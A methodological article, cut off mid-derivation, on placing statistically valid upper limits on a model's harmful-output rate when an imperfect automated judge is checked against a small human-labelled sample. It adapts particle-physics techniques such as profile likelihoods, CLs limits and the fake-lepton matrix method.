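# Upper limits on harmful model outputs when an automated judge is checked against a small human-labelled sample

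## Counting harmful outputs with a judge that makes mistakes

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model produces harmful outputs. Evaluators collect the model's responses to a set of prompts, decide which responses are harmful, and report the harmful share. The prompts may be plain requests for help with a crime, long conversations with a simulated user, or a sample of everyday traffic. Some evaluations add jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's training to refuse. The harmful share is then usually called the "attack success rate".

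People used to decide which outputs were harmful, but evaluations now generate far more text than people can read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) calls manual review prohibitively expensive at current scale, and one of the attacks it studies makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Evaluators therefore use a judge, which is a language model or a specially trained classifier that marks each output as harmful (flagged) or not (unflagged). The judge makes mistakes, so evaluators have people label a small number of outputs by hand to estimate how often it is wrong. The statistical problem is to use those labels and the judge's verdicts to work out how many outputs could be harmful.

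AI companies publish judge-scored rates of harmful outputs in their models' safety documents. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took de-identified user conversations with an earlier model, regenerated the last turn with the new one, and labelled the new outputs automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so about 0.047% would. OpenAI warns that traffic and labelling pipelines drift over time, and it uses these figures mainly to catch large regressions. Its account of the exercise describes no human check of the labels.

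Other companies describe some human checking, but it leaves the judge's error rates unknown. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives automated safety scores as changes from the previous model, such as a rise of 1.17 percentage points in text violations. Reviewers then read the flagged content and found that nearly all of it was either harmless or not egregious. Because they read only flagged content, they could find false alarms but not harm that the judge missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% on the company's consumer site. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and its policy experts read transcripts to characterise the model's behaviour, but the company gives no error rates for the grading.

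### The two error rates and the two samples

We want to know the harm rate, θ, which is the true share of a model's outputs, over a stated set of prompts, that careful human labellers would call harmful. We treat the human label as the truth and assume that labellers have some way of settling their disagreements.

The judge's true-positive rate, t, is the probability that it flags a harmful output (machine-learning papers call this recall, and medical papers call it sensitivity). Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless output. A perfect judge has t = 1 and f = 0.

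The data consist of a large judge-only sample, whose outputs have only the judge's verdict, and a small control sample, whose outputs also have a human label. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying models with imperfect judges, draws both samples at random from one dataset. A control sample drawn at random from the evaluated outputs is called a random control subset. It has the same harm rate as the judge-only sample, so its human labels can be used to estimate θ directly. A separate control sample, collected elsewhere, can be used to estimate t and f but not θ.

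The way outputs are chosen for labelling affects what the labels can be used to estimate. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had a human annotator label 185 responses selected to include extra unsafe ones, so the harmful share among them is a poor guide to the harm rate in the full set. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only outputs that one judge had already flagged. This is a sensible way to study false alarms, but it gives no estimate of that judge's t, because no human labelled the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

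### The share of outputs that a judge flags

Let p be the probability that the judge flags a randomly chosen output. A flag arises in one of two ways. The output is harmful, with probability θ, and the judge catches it, with probability t; or the output is harmless, with probability 1 − θ, and the judge flags it anyway, with probability f. Adding the two gives

p = tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ.

The flagged share therefore rises linearly with the harm rate θ, with slope t − f, from f when the model produces no harmful outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same relationship and the direction of the bias in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The flagged share overstates the harm rate when θ is below f/(f + 1 − t) and understates it when θ is above that value. For a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, that value is about 17%.

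In safety evaluations of well-trained models, the harm rate is usually far below the crossover. Suppose this judge reads 100,000 outputs from a model with a harm rate of 0.1%. On average, 100 outputs are harmful, and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless outputs, or 1,998. The total is 2,088 flagged outputs, almost all of them false alarms. That is about 2.1% of outputs, some twenty times the true rate. If the harm rate doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 2.09% to 2.18%.

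Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, is a poor summary of a judge because it depends on the harm rate as well as on t and f. Only 90 of those 2,088 flags are right, a precision of about 4%. With the same t and f, the judge's precision rises to 97% on a set where 45% of outputs are harmful. A precision measured on one set of outputs therefore cannot correct the flagged share on another set with a different harm rate.

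If OpenAI's 0.047% harassment figure were simply the share of outputs the judge flagged, the judge's false-positive rate f could be no higher than about 0.047% on that traffic, since false alarms alone would otherwise exceed the total. That limit on f is reassuring, but the figure doesn't constrain t, the share of harmful outputs the judge catches. With no false alarms, the harm rate would be 0.052% if t were 0.9 and about 0.47% if t were 0.1. If every flag were a false alarm, the harm rate could be zero.

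When t and f are known, inverting the line recovers the harm rate:

θ = (p − f)/(t − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires t to exceed f, so the judge must flag harmful outputs at a higher rate than harmless ones. With p = 2.088%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, it gives a harmful-output rate of exactly 0.1%. In practice evaluators don't know t or f, so Lee and colleagues substitute estimates from a human-labelled sample.

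When harm is rare, the substitution is unreliable. If the control sample contains 500 harmless outputs, the judge should flag about 10 of them, give or take 3. If it flags 7, the estimate of f is 1.4% and the corrected harm rate is 0.78%, nearly eight times the true rate. If it flags 13, the corrected harm rate is −0.59%. Chance alone could easily produce either result, and collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't help, because the error is in the estimate of f.

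### How large the errors are in practice

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 completions from the validation set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with model responses. Three people had labelled each completion, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. One judge was HarmBench's dedicated classifier. The other three were small, openly available language models, each given a short prompt asking whether the response complied with the harmful request. Gao's precision, recall and accuracy figures together imply about 270 harmful completions and 326 harmless ones. The last two columns below follow from these counts.

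| Judge | Precision | Recall (t) | False-positive rate (f) | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | about 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | about 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | about 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | under 1% | 3% |

The human labellers called 45% of these completions harmful. Depending on the judge, an evaluator could have reported a rate from 3% to 53%. The classifier misses very few harmful completions but flags many harmless ones, while the two Qwen models seldom flag harmless completions but miss most of the harmful ones. If the classifier kept the same t and f on outputs with a harm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 16% of them, and only about one in 165 flagged outputs would be harmful.

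These numbers should not be generalized to all judges. Gao did not tune the prompts of the language-model judges and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of their low recall. The three models are also much smaller than the best ones available in 2026. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human labels on 855 responses. The judge flagged 79 of the 83 responses that the human annotator called unsafe and 35 of the 772 that the annotator called safe, so t is about 0.95 and f is about 4.5%. Overall, the judge flagged 13.3% of the responses, while the annotator called 9.7% unsafe.

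*Remembering More, Risking More* treats the judge-scored violation rate as an upper bound on the true rate, because its judge's errors were overwhelmingly false alarms. This is correct on average, as long as the error rates hold. But the bound can never fall much below f, the judge's false-alarm rate. Even a model that produced no harmful outputs would get a bound of about 4.5% from this judge, so the bound cannot show that harm is rarer than one output in a thousand.

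False alarms can be much more common than that. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), three judges of increasing size rated 41%, 55% and 32% of 194 responses as dangerous, while human labellers rated 15% as dangerous. The judges' main mistake was to flag responses that acknowledged a danger and then declined to give harmful advice. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran the attacks of a widely used vulnerability scanner and scored each response with both the scanner's default evaluators and a language-model judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Schwinn and colleagues found that error rates also vary between models and attacks, so someone evaluating a model cannot simply take t and f from another paper.

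### Why a safety claim needs an upper limit

The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the model responded harmlessly to 100.00% of harmful requests about child safety. The table gives no margin of error for that figure, though it gives ±0.05 points for a sister model's 99.95%. The usual textbook margin is a multiple of √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), where θ̂ is the estimated harm rate and n is the number of outputs. When no harmful outputs are counted, this margin is zero whether n is 50 or 50,000, even though zero out of 50,000 is much stronger evidence of safety than zero out of 50.

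Even a good estimate of the harm rate falls below the true value about half the time, so a developer who claimed "the harm rate is at most our estimate" would be wrong that often. A claim that harm is rare needs a number that seldom falls below the true rate. A 95% upper limit is computed by a rule that gives a value at or above the true rate, θ, in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure, including sampling and labelling. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the limit is at or above θ. The 95% describes how the rule performs over many repetitions, not the probability that θ lies below the limit from one particular evaluation.

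The simplest upper limit needs no judge. Suppose people label n outputs, chosen independently, and find none of them harmful. If the harm rate is θ, each output is harmless with probability 1 − θ, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper limit is the largest θ at which this chance is still at least 5%, so it solves

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is approximately −θ, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This is a valid 95% upper limit because, if the true rate were above 3/n, a sample with no harmful outputs would occur less than 5% of the time. Finding one harmful output instead of none raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

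Human labelling is expensive under the rule of three, because a limit of 1% takes 300 labels, all harmless, and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. A judge can replace the human labellers, but the limit then depends on t, the share of harmful outputs the judge flags. If it flags none of n outputs, the rule limits the flagged share, p, to 3/n. Since p is at least tθ, the harm rate θ is at most 3/(tn). For a judge with t = 0.9 this is 3.3/n, but if nobody has measured t, the limit can't be calculated.

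### The question when the error rates are themselves uncertain

A judge usually does flag something, and a limit then has to separate harm from false alarms. The tool for this is the likelihood: the probability of the observed data, regarded as a function of the unknown quantities. If the judge flags k outputs out of N in the judge-only sample, the likelihood is proportional to

pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, with p = f + (t − f)θ.

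The three unknowns affect the judge-only sample only through p, so combinations that give the same p fit it equally well. With t fixed at 0.9, for example, p is 2.088% if the harm rate is 0.1% and f = 2%, if the harm rate is 1% and f = 1.2%, or if the harm rate is zero and f = 2.088%. Distinguishing these combinations requires human labels, however many verdicts the judge adds.

Here t and f are nuisance parameters, unknown quantities that the analysis must account for but that are not its target. Ignoring their uncertainty can make the upper limit too low. In the example of 100,000 outputs with a true harm rate of 0.1%, imagine that the evaluator knows t exactly but estimates f from 500 harmless outputs in the control sample. If the evaluator computes a 95% upper limit from the judge's verdicts as though that estimate were exact, the limit falls below the true harm rate about 42% of the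 time, so its coverage is about 58%. This happens when the judge flags 11 or more of the 500 by chance, because the evaluator then overestimates f and attributes too many of the judge's flags to false alarms.

Particle physicists face a similar problem when they look for a rare signal over a background known only from a control sample. Their standard tool is the profile likelihood, which sets the nuisance parameters to their best-fitting values at each candidate signal rate. The question is whether this method can give a 95% upper limit on the harm rate that keeps its coverage when t and f are both uncertain and harmful outputs are rare.

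## How particle physicists set an upper limit when the background is uncertain

To search for a new particle, physicists count the collisions, called events, that pass a set of selection criteria. They choose criteria that events producing the new particle would often meet and ordinary events seldom would. The events that pass make up the signal region. They always include some ordinary events, called the background. The count n in the signal region has expected value s + b, where s and b are the expected numbers of signal and background events. Physicists want to know s, and b is a nuisance parameter.

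The outputs a judge flags are also a mix of signal (harmful outputs) and background (false alarms). In *VERaiPHY*, a guide to statistics for machine learning in physics, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) equate the true-positive rate with what physicists call signal efficiency, and the false-positive rate with the background misidentification rate.

Physicists cannot separate s from b using the count n alone, so they also count events in a control region chosen to contain plenty of background and almost no signal. The count there, m, has expected value τb, where τ is the ratio of expected background events in the control region to those in the signal region. We assume for now that τ is known exactly.

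### The joint likelihood and the best-fitting background

Both counts follow the Poisson distribution, which applies when there are very many opportunities for an event and each has a small chance of producing one. If the expected count is μ, the probability of observing exactly n events is μⁿe^(−μ)/n!. The two regions contain different events, so the probability of the whole data set is the product of two such terms:

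L(s, b) = [(s + b)ⁿ e^(−(s + b)) / n!] × [(τb)ᵐ e^(−τb) / m!].

*Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010), whose methods are standard at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), uses this joint likelihood. The first term depends on both s and b, but the second depends only on b, so physicists can use the control region to estimate the background.

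If n = 12, m = 30 and τ = 3, the control region gives an estimate of 30/3 = 10 background events in the signal region, which leaves 12 − 10 = 2 for the signal. These values maximise the likelihood because they make the expected counts equal the observed counts, 12 and 30. They are written with a hat, as ŝ = 2 and b̂ = 10.

An upper limit requires a test of larger values of s. Could s be 9? If b stayed at 10, the signal region should contain 19 events, which is a poor match for 12. But b is uncertain, and a slightly smaller background would fit better. Profiling means finding the best b for each candidate s. Setting the derivative of ln L with respect to b to zero gives

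n/(s + b) + m/b = 1 + τ.

This is a quadratic equation in b, and its positive solution is

b̂(s) = {n + m − (1 + τ)s + √[(n + m − (1 + τ)s)² + 4(1 + τ)ms]} / [2(1 + τ)].

At s = 9 this is (6 + 66)/8 = 9. The expected counts are then 18 in the signal region, where physicists observed 12, and 27 in the control region, where they observed 30. Lowering b further would improve the fit in the signal region but worsen the fit in the control region by more.

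Substituting b̂(s) into the joint likelihood gives the profile likelihood, which depends on s alone. A Bayesian would instead average over b, weighting each value by its probability. Unlike profiling, this requires a prior distribution. Grosso and colleagues note that the two approaches agree when the distributions are Gaussian.

### From the likelihood ratio to a 95% limit

The profile likelihood ratio compares the best fit at a given s with the best fit overall:

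λ(s) = L(s, b̂(s)) / L(ŝ, b̂).

It lies between 0 and 1, and a small value means that the data fit that s badly. Physicists usually work with −2 ln λ(s), which grows as the fit worsens. To set an upper limit, Cowan and colleagues define the test statistic

q(s) = −2 ln λ(s) if ŝ ≤ s, and q(s) = 0 if ŝ > s.

The second case makes the test one-sided. Observing more events than expected for a candidate s is no reason to think the true signal is smaller than s, so it should not count against s when setting an upper limit.

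In the example, the factorials cancel and q(9) is

2 × [12 ln(12/18) + 30 ln(30/27) + (18 + 27) − (12 + 30)] = 2.59.

Whether 2.59 is large depends on how q(s) would vary over many repetitions of the experiment if s were the true value. When the counts are large, ŝ follows a Gaussian distribution around the true s, with some standard deviation σ. In that case q(s) is approximately (s − ŝ)²/σ² whenever ŝ falls below s. A Gaussian variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so q(s) exceeds 1.645² ≈ 2.71 in 5% of repetitions. Physicists reject every s for which q(s) is above 2.71, and the 95% upper limit is the largest s that survives. The rule rejects the true s in only 5% of repetitions, so the limit is at or above the true value in the other 95%. (A two-sided test at the same level would use 1.96² ≈ 3.84, because it would also reject values of s that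 are too small.)

The table shows q(s) for several candidate values, first with b profiled and then with b fixed at exactly 10.

| Candidate s | Best-fitting b | q(s), b profiled | q(s), b fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 2.59 | 2.97 |
| 12 | 8.8 | 4.87 | 5.45 |

With b profiled, q(s) reaches 2.71 at s ≈ 9.2, which is the upper limit. With b fixed at 10, the limit is s ≈ 8.6, so uncertainty about the background raises it by 0.6 events. A smaller control region would raise the limit further, to about 10.0 with τ = 1 and m = 10, even though the estimate of b would still be 10.

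The formula ŝ + 1.645σ avoids the scan but gives too low a limit here. With the usual estimate σ = √(n + m/τ²) = √(12 + 30/9) ≈ 3.9, the limit is 8.4 instead of 9.2. The error arises because σ depends on s. If s were 9, the expected count in the signal region would be larger, and the count would vary more. Cowan and colleagues therefore recommend solving for the limit numerically.

In large samples, the threshold of 2.71 is the same whatever the true value of b, so physicists can use it without knowing the background. It is based on a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues, 2019) lists five conditions that the theorem needs, the first of which is enough data. With small counts, the coverage can differ from 95%.

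### Several regions in one fit

Real searches have many sources of background and often a control region for each. Baak, Besjes and colleagues (2014), in *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis*, describe the software that the ATLAS experiment at the LHC has used since 2012 as its standard tool in searches for supersymmetric particles. Its likelihood has the form

L = (Poisson term for the signal region) × (Poisson terms for the control regions) × (constraint terms).

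All the terms share one set of parameters. If a background appears in three regions, the same unknown parameter scales it in all three, and a single fit, called a simultaneous fit, finds the value that best matches all the counts. The regions must share no events, since otherwise the probabilities could not be multiplied. Cowan and colleagues stress that a limit from real data needs such a global fit with one common signal parameter.

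The fit also relies on the ratio of background in the signal region to background in the control region, which Baak and colleagues call a transfer factor and usually take from simulation. In the counting example it is 1/τ, or one third. If the true ratio were different, the estimate of b would be wrong however many events the control region contained. To check the ratio, physicists set aside validation regions, which lie between the control and signal regions and are not used in the fit. They compare the predicted background with the counts there, and by convention look at the signal region only after the two agree.

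Constraint terms allow for quantities that physicists have measured elsewhere with some error. Suppose simulation gives τ = 3 with a standard error of 0.3. The likelihood then gains a Gaussian factor,

exp[−(τ − 3)² / (2 × 0.3²)],

and τ becomes a second nuisance parameter to profile along with b. The fit can now move τ away from 3 to accommodate a larger signal, but it pays a penalty that grows with the distance. In the example this raises the limit from 9.2 to about 9.3. The increase is small because the Poisson fluctuations in n and m are much larger than the error that τ adds.

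A constraint term should represent a measurement. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), which applies these likelihoods to a rare particle decay, states that in frequentist statistics such terms can come only from auxiliary measurements, such as a count in a control region. The formula in *pyhf* (2022), a software package for building these models, likewise combines a term for the main counts in every region with a set of terms for the auxiliary data. A Gaussian constraint is often just a convenient summary of the auxiliary data. When those data are a small count, it is safer to use the count's own distribution in the likelihood, because a Gaussian can give weight to impossible values such as a negative rate.

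### Predicting the limit before the data arrive

Physicists want to know in advance how strong a limit an experiment is likely to give. They could simulate thousands of data sets, compute the limit for each and take the median. A much quicker way is to compute the limit once, on an artificial data set in which every count equals its expected value. Cowan and colleagues call this the Asimov data set, after a short story by Isaac Asimov in which a single representative voter replaces the whole electorate. Physicists had already used the shortcut on intuitive grounds before Cowan and colleagues justified it mathematically in 2010.

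Suppose physicists expect b = 10 and no signal in the counting example. The Asimov data set is then n = 10 and m = 30. Scanning q(s) as before gives a limit of about 6.7, which approximates the median limit if there is no signal. Because q(s) reaches 2.71 at a distance of 1.645σ from zero, σ ≈ 6.7/1.645 ≈ 4.1. Moving the median up and down by one σ gives a band from about 2.6 to 10.8, which should contain the limit in roughly two thirds of repetitions. The observed limit of 9.2 is above the median because the signal region had 12 events instead of 10, but it is within the band.

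The counts in an Asimov data set don't have to be whole numbers, because the factorials cancel in the likelihood ratio. In simulations of a counting experiment, Cowan and colleagues found that the Asimov value of a closely related test statistic closely approximated the median except when the expected signal and background counts were both very small. Before paying for human labels, an evaluator could use an Asimov data set to estimate what limit the planned number of labels would probably give.

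### When the count falls below the background

The rule so far is designed to reject the true s in 5% of repetitions, even when the true s is zero. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (Cowan, 2013) gives the exact Poisson limit for a known background b as the value of s at which the probability of observing n events or fewer is 5%. If b is known to be 10 and the signal region has only 4 events, this happens when s + b = 9.15. The upper limit on s is then −0.85, which rules out every possible value of s, including zero.

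The less extreme cases are more dangerous because they don't look absurd. With 5 observed events the limit is 0.5, so a physicist could claim to have excluded a signal of one event. But with 10 expected background events, the experiment can hardly distinguish a mean of 10 from a mean of 11. The strong limit comes from an unusually low background and has little to do with the experiment's ability to detect a signal.

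The CLs method, which the physicist Alex Read proposed, prevents such claims by dividing one probability by another:

CLs = P(n events or fewer, if the mean is s + b) / P(n events or fewer, if the mean is b).

Physicists then reject s only if CLs is at most 5%. With 4 events and b = 10, the numerator for s = 1 is 1.5%, so the ordinary rule would reject that signal. The denominator is 2.9%, because 4 events would be surprisingly few even with no signal. CLs is therefore about 52%, which is too high to reject s = 1. The CLs upper limit on s is 4.3.

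When the count is close to or above what the background predicts, the denominator is closer to one and the method changes the limit little. For the original count of 12, with b known, the exact Poisson limit is 9.4 and the CLs limit is about 10.0. The exact limit is higher than the 8.6 from the threshold of 2.71 because that threshold is a large-sample approximation. Since the denominator is never more than one, a CLs limit is never below the ordinary one. The drawback of this protection is that coverage is above 95%, sometimes by a lot. Cowan also notes that, for a Poisson count, the CLs limit equals the Bayesian limit that gives equal prior weight to every non-negative s.

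If the signal region has no events, the probability of that result is e^(−(s + b)) with signal and background, and e^(−b) with background alone. Their ratio is e^(−s), which equals 5% at s = 3.0 whatever the background, and this is the 3 in the rule of three. An experiment with a background therefore cannot set a stronger CLs limit than one with no background and no observed events.

An evaluator can face the same problem when an overestimate of f makes the corrected harm rate negative. An upper limit that fell to zero because of such an estimate would reflect chance in the control sample and would not be evidence that the model is safe.

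### The matrix method for fake leptons

The counting example treats the background in the signal region as a single unknown number. Another particle physics method, the one most similar to judge correction, deals directly with a classifier that makes two kinds of mistake.

Many searches at the LHC look for leptons (here meaning electrons and muons) because they often indicate an interesting collision. Some apparent leptons are misleading, however. For example, a jet of other particles can resemble an electron, or a real muon can come from the decay of a particle inside a jet. Physicists call these fake or non-prompt leptons ("fake" for short), and simulations predict their number poorly. *Tools for estimating fake/non-prompt lepton backgrounds with the ATLAS detector* (2022), by the ATLAS Collaboration, describes how the collaboration estimates their number from data.

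They apply two sets of criteria. Every candidate meets the baseline criteria. Those that also meet a stricter set are "tight", and the rest are "loose". A real lepton in the baseline sample is tight with probability ε_r, the real efficiency, and a fake one is tight with probability ε_f, the fake efficiency. If the sample contains N_r real and N_f fake leptons, the expected counts are

N_tight = ε_r N_r + ε_f N_f

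N_loose = (1 − ε_r) N_r + (1 − ε_f) N_f.

The four coefficients form a matrix, which gives the method its name. With two equations and two unknowns, physicists can invert the matrix. Writing N for the total, N_tight + N_loose, the solution for the real leptons is

N_r = (N_tight − ε_f N) / (ε_r − ε_f).

Dividing both sides by N gives the share of real leptons, which can be set beside the Rogan–Gladen correction for the harm rate:

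N_r/N = (N_tight/N − ε_f) / (ε_r − ε_f)

θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

The two formulas are the same algebra with different names.

| Fake-lepton estimate | Judge-scored evaluation |
|---|---|
| Baseline candidates | All evaluated outputs |
| Tight candidates | Flagged outputs |
| Loose candidates | Unflagged outputs |
| Real leptons | Harmful outputs |
| Fake leptons | Harmless outputs |
| Real efficiency, ε_r | True-positive rate, t |
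| Fake efficiency, ε_f | False-positive rate, f |

Suppose that 760 of 1,000 candidates are tight, with ε_r = 0.9 and ε_f = 0.2. The formula gives (760 − 200)/0.7 = 800 real leptons, which leaves 200 fake ones. Of the fakes, 20% are tight, so 40 of the 760 tight candidates are fake. ATLAS physicists usually want this last number because they analyse the tight sample. An evaluator wants the total number of harmful outputs, which corresponds to the 800 real leptons.

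The target can also be much rarer in a safety evaluation. Most of the leptons in this example are real, whereas only one model output in a thousand may be harmful. This changes which efficiency matters more. Differentiating the formula for N_r shows that a small error in ε_f shifts the answer by N_f/(ε_r − ε_f) times that error, and a small error in ε_r shifts it by N_r/(ε_r − ε_f) times that error. With 100 harmful outputs among 100,000, an error in f therefore shifts the estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in t.

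### What the likelihood version changes

Inverting the matrix works well for large samples, but *A Poisson likelihood approach to fake lepton estimation with the matrix method* (Varnes, 2016) identifies three weaknesses that are worst in small samples: the estimated number of fakes can be negative, the calculation becomes unstable when the two efficiencies are close, and the stated uncertainty can be unreliable.

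A small example shows the first and third of these. The standard version estimates the number of fakes in the tight sample by adding up a weight for each candidate. With ε_r = 0.9 and ε_f = 0.2, a loose candidate has a weight of about 0.26 and a tight one about −0.03. If there are five tight candidates and no loose ones, the estimate is −0.14 fakes, which is impossible. The usual formula for its uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, gives only ±0.06, so the error bar doesn't reach zero.

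The likelihood version replaces the matrix inversion with a fit. The numbers of real and fake leptons are unknowns that cannot be negative, and the matrix converts them into predicted tight and loose counts. The fit finds the values that make the observed counts most probable, and the uncertainty comes from how quickly the likelihood falls from its maximum. For the five tight candidates, the fit gives zero fakes with an upward uncertainty of about 0.13.

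With fixed efficiencies and a single lepton per event, the likelihood fit and the inversion give the same estimate whenever the inversion gives no negative numbers, because two unknowns can match two counts exactly. Unlike the inversion, the fit keeps estimates from going below zero, and it gives a better uncertainty when counts are small. An upper limit on a rare harm requires both.

Varnes tested the method on simulated samples of 5, 100 and 1,000 events with two leptons each. The likelihood estimates were never negative, and in the small samples they were much closer to the true values than the standard estimates were. The ATLAS Collaboration ran similar tests with 10 and 1,000 events. With 1,000 events and well-separated efficiencies, the likelihood method performed about as well as the alternatives. With 10 events it had the smallest uncertainties, but its estimates were too high when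 the true number of fakes was small, because an estimate that cannot go below zero has little room to err downwards. A harm rate estimated this way would have the same upward bias when harm is rare. *Reformulation of a likelihood approach to fake-lepton estimation* (2021) keeps the Poisson terms but recasts the problem in Bayesian form to address limitations of the original matrix method.

Evaluators should not copy the physicists' practice of treating the efficiencies as fixed. Varnes's full likelihood includes Gaussian constraint terms for both efficiencies, but he drops them because the efficiencies differ from lepton to lepton, and fitting them all would add a great many parameters and make the fit slow and unstable. The ATLAS version also keeps the efficiencies fixed during the fit. ATLAS physicists take the real efficiency from corrected simulations and usually measure the fake efficiency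 in a separate data sample. They allow for errors after the fit, for example by changing each efficiency by its uncertainty and recording how far the answer moves. For them, the statistical part of this error is usually not the largest.

For a judge checked against a few hundred human labels, it often is. Fixing f at its estimated value would repeat the mistake that cut coverage to about 58% in the earlier example of 100,000 outputs. The practical objection is also much weaker, because a basic model of a judge has only two error rates, t and f. Both can stay in the likelihood as nuisance parameters, with the human labels as the control region that constrains them.

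## One likelihood for the judge's verdicts and the human labels

Particle physicists usually write the expected count in the signal region as μs + b. Here s is the number of signal events that a theory predicts, and μ, the signal strength, multiplies it: μ = 0 means no signal and μ = 1 means exactly the predicted amount. A judge-scored evaluation has a similar structure. Among N outputs, the expected number of flags is

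Ntθ + Nf(1 − θ).

The first term counts the harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the second counts its false positives. The table shows which terms correspond and where the match is only approximate.

| Particle physics | Judge-scored evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength, μ | Harm rate, θ | θ is a share between 0 and 1, and no theory predicts it |
| Expected background, b | Expected false alarms, Nf(1 − θ) | False alarms become slightly rarer as θ rises |
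| Signal efficiency | True-positive rate, t | Physicists often take the efficiency from simulation, whereas evaluators need human labels |
| Control region | Control sample | Labellers can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones individually |

The counts also follow different distributions. Physicists' counts are Poisson, but an evaluator chooses N in advance, so the number of flags is binomial, with standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)) instead of √(Np). For 20,000 outputs and a flagged share of 4.5%, the difference is small: 29.3 flags instead of 30. If the judge flagged half the outputs, the Poisson formula would overstate the standard deviation by 41%. The binomial formula is no harder to compute, so we use it throughout.

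The last row of the table matters most. A physicist can't inspect one event and tell whether it is signal or background, so the control region has to contain almost no signal, and a transfer factor has to connect it to the signal region. Human labellers can classify each output in a control sample, so the sample can contain both harmful and harmless outputs and be used to estimate both t and f. If it is a random control subset, it also needs no transfer factor, because its outputs come from the same population as the judge-only sample.

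### The likelihood for each kind of control sample

A human label and a verdict place each output of a random control subset in one of four cells, with these probabilities:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | θt | θ(1 − t) |
| Harmless | (1 − θ)f | (1 − θ)(1 − f) |

Let n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ be the numbers of outputs in the cells. The first subscript is 1 if the human label is "harmful", and the second is 1 if the judge flagged the output. In the judge-only sample, the judge flags k of N outputs, each with probability p = f + (t − f)θ. If the outputs are independent and the two samples don't overlap, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

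ln L(θ, t, f) = n₁₁ ln[θt] + n₁₀ ln[θ(1 − t)] + n₀₁ ln[(1 − θ)f] + n₀₀ ln[(1 − θ)(1 − f)] + k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p).

We have dropped constants that don't depend on the three unknowns. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) write the log-likelihood with the same six terms in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Physicists would call this a simultaneous fit, because one set of parameters has to fit both samples.

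A separate control sample informs only t and f, so its four terms leave θ out:

ln L(θ, t, f) = n₁₁ ln t + n₁₀ ln(1 − t) + n₀₁ ln f + n₀₀ ln(1 − f) + k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p).

Subtracting this from the formula for the random subset leaves

(n₁₁ + n₁₀) ln θ + (n₀₁ + n₀₀) ln(1 − θ),

which is the log-likelihood for an evaluation that uses human labels alone. A random control subset therefore provides the same information about the judge as a separate sample with the same counts, and it measures the harm rate directly as well.

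The two versions also differ in how closely they resemble a physics model. In the models that *Accelerating Discovery* uses, auxiliary measurements constrain only the nuisance parameters, not the quantity of interest. A separate control sample fits this pattern because it constrains t and f but leaves θ free, whereas a random control subset constrains all three.

Epidemiologists often face the separate version, because they usually take a diagnostic test's accuracy from an earlier validation study. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, built a profile-likelihood interval for this version and applied it to a survey of house finches. Of 2,971 birds, 51 tested positive for a parasite. In validation, the test had correctly classified 32 of 33 infected birds and all 20 uninfected ones. The 95% interval for the infected share runs from 0 to 2.3%. It reaches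 zero because 20 correct results on uninfected birds can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which would account for all 51 positives.

A separate sample can save labelling because evaluators can reuse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that one set of estimates of t and f can in principle serve for many models, while methods built on a random subset need fresh labels for each model. The saving depends on the judge having the same error rates on every model's outputs.

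### Splitting the likelihood into three proportions

For a random control subset, a change of variables makes the six-term formula much simpler. Keep the flagged share p, and replace t and f with two other quantities:

- a, the harmful share among flagged outputs, which equals θt/p
- c, the harmful share among unflagged outputs, which equals θ(1 − t)/(1 − p).

The four cell probabilities become pa, (1 − p)c, p(1 − a) and (1 − p)(1 − c). Substituting them and collecting terms gives

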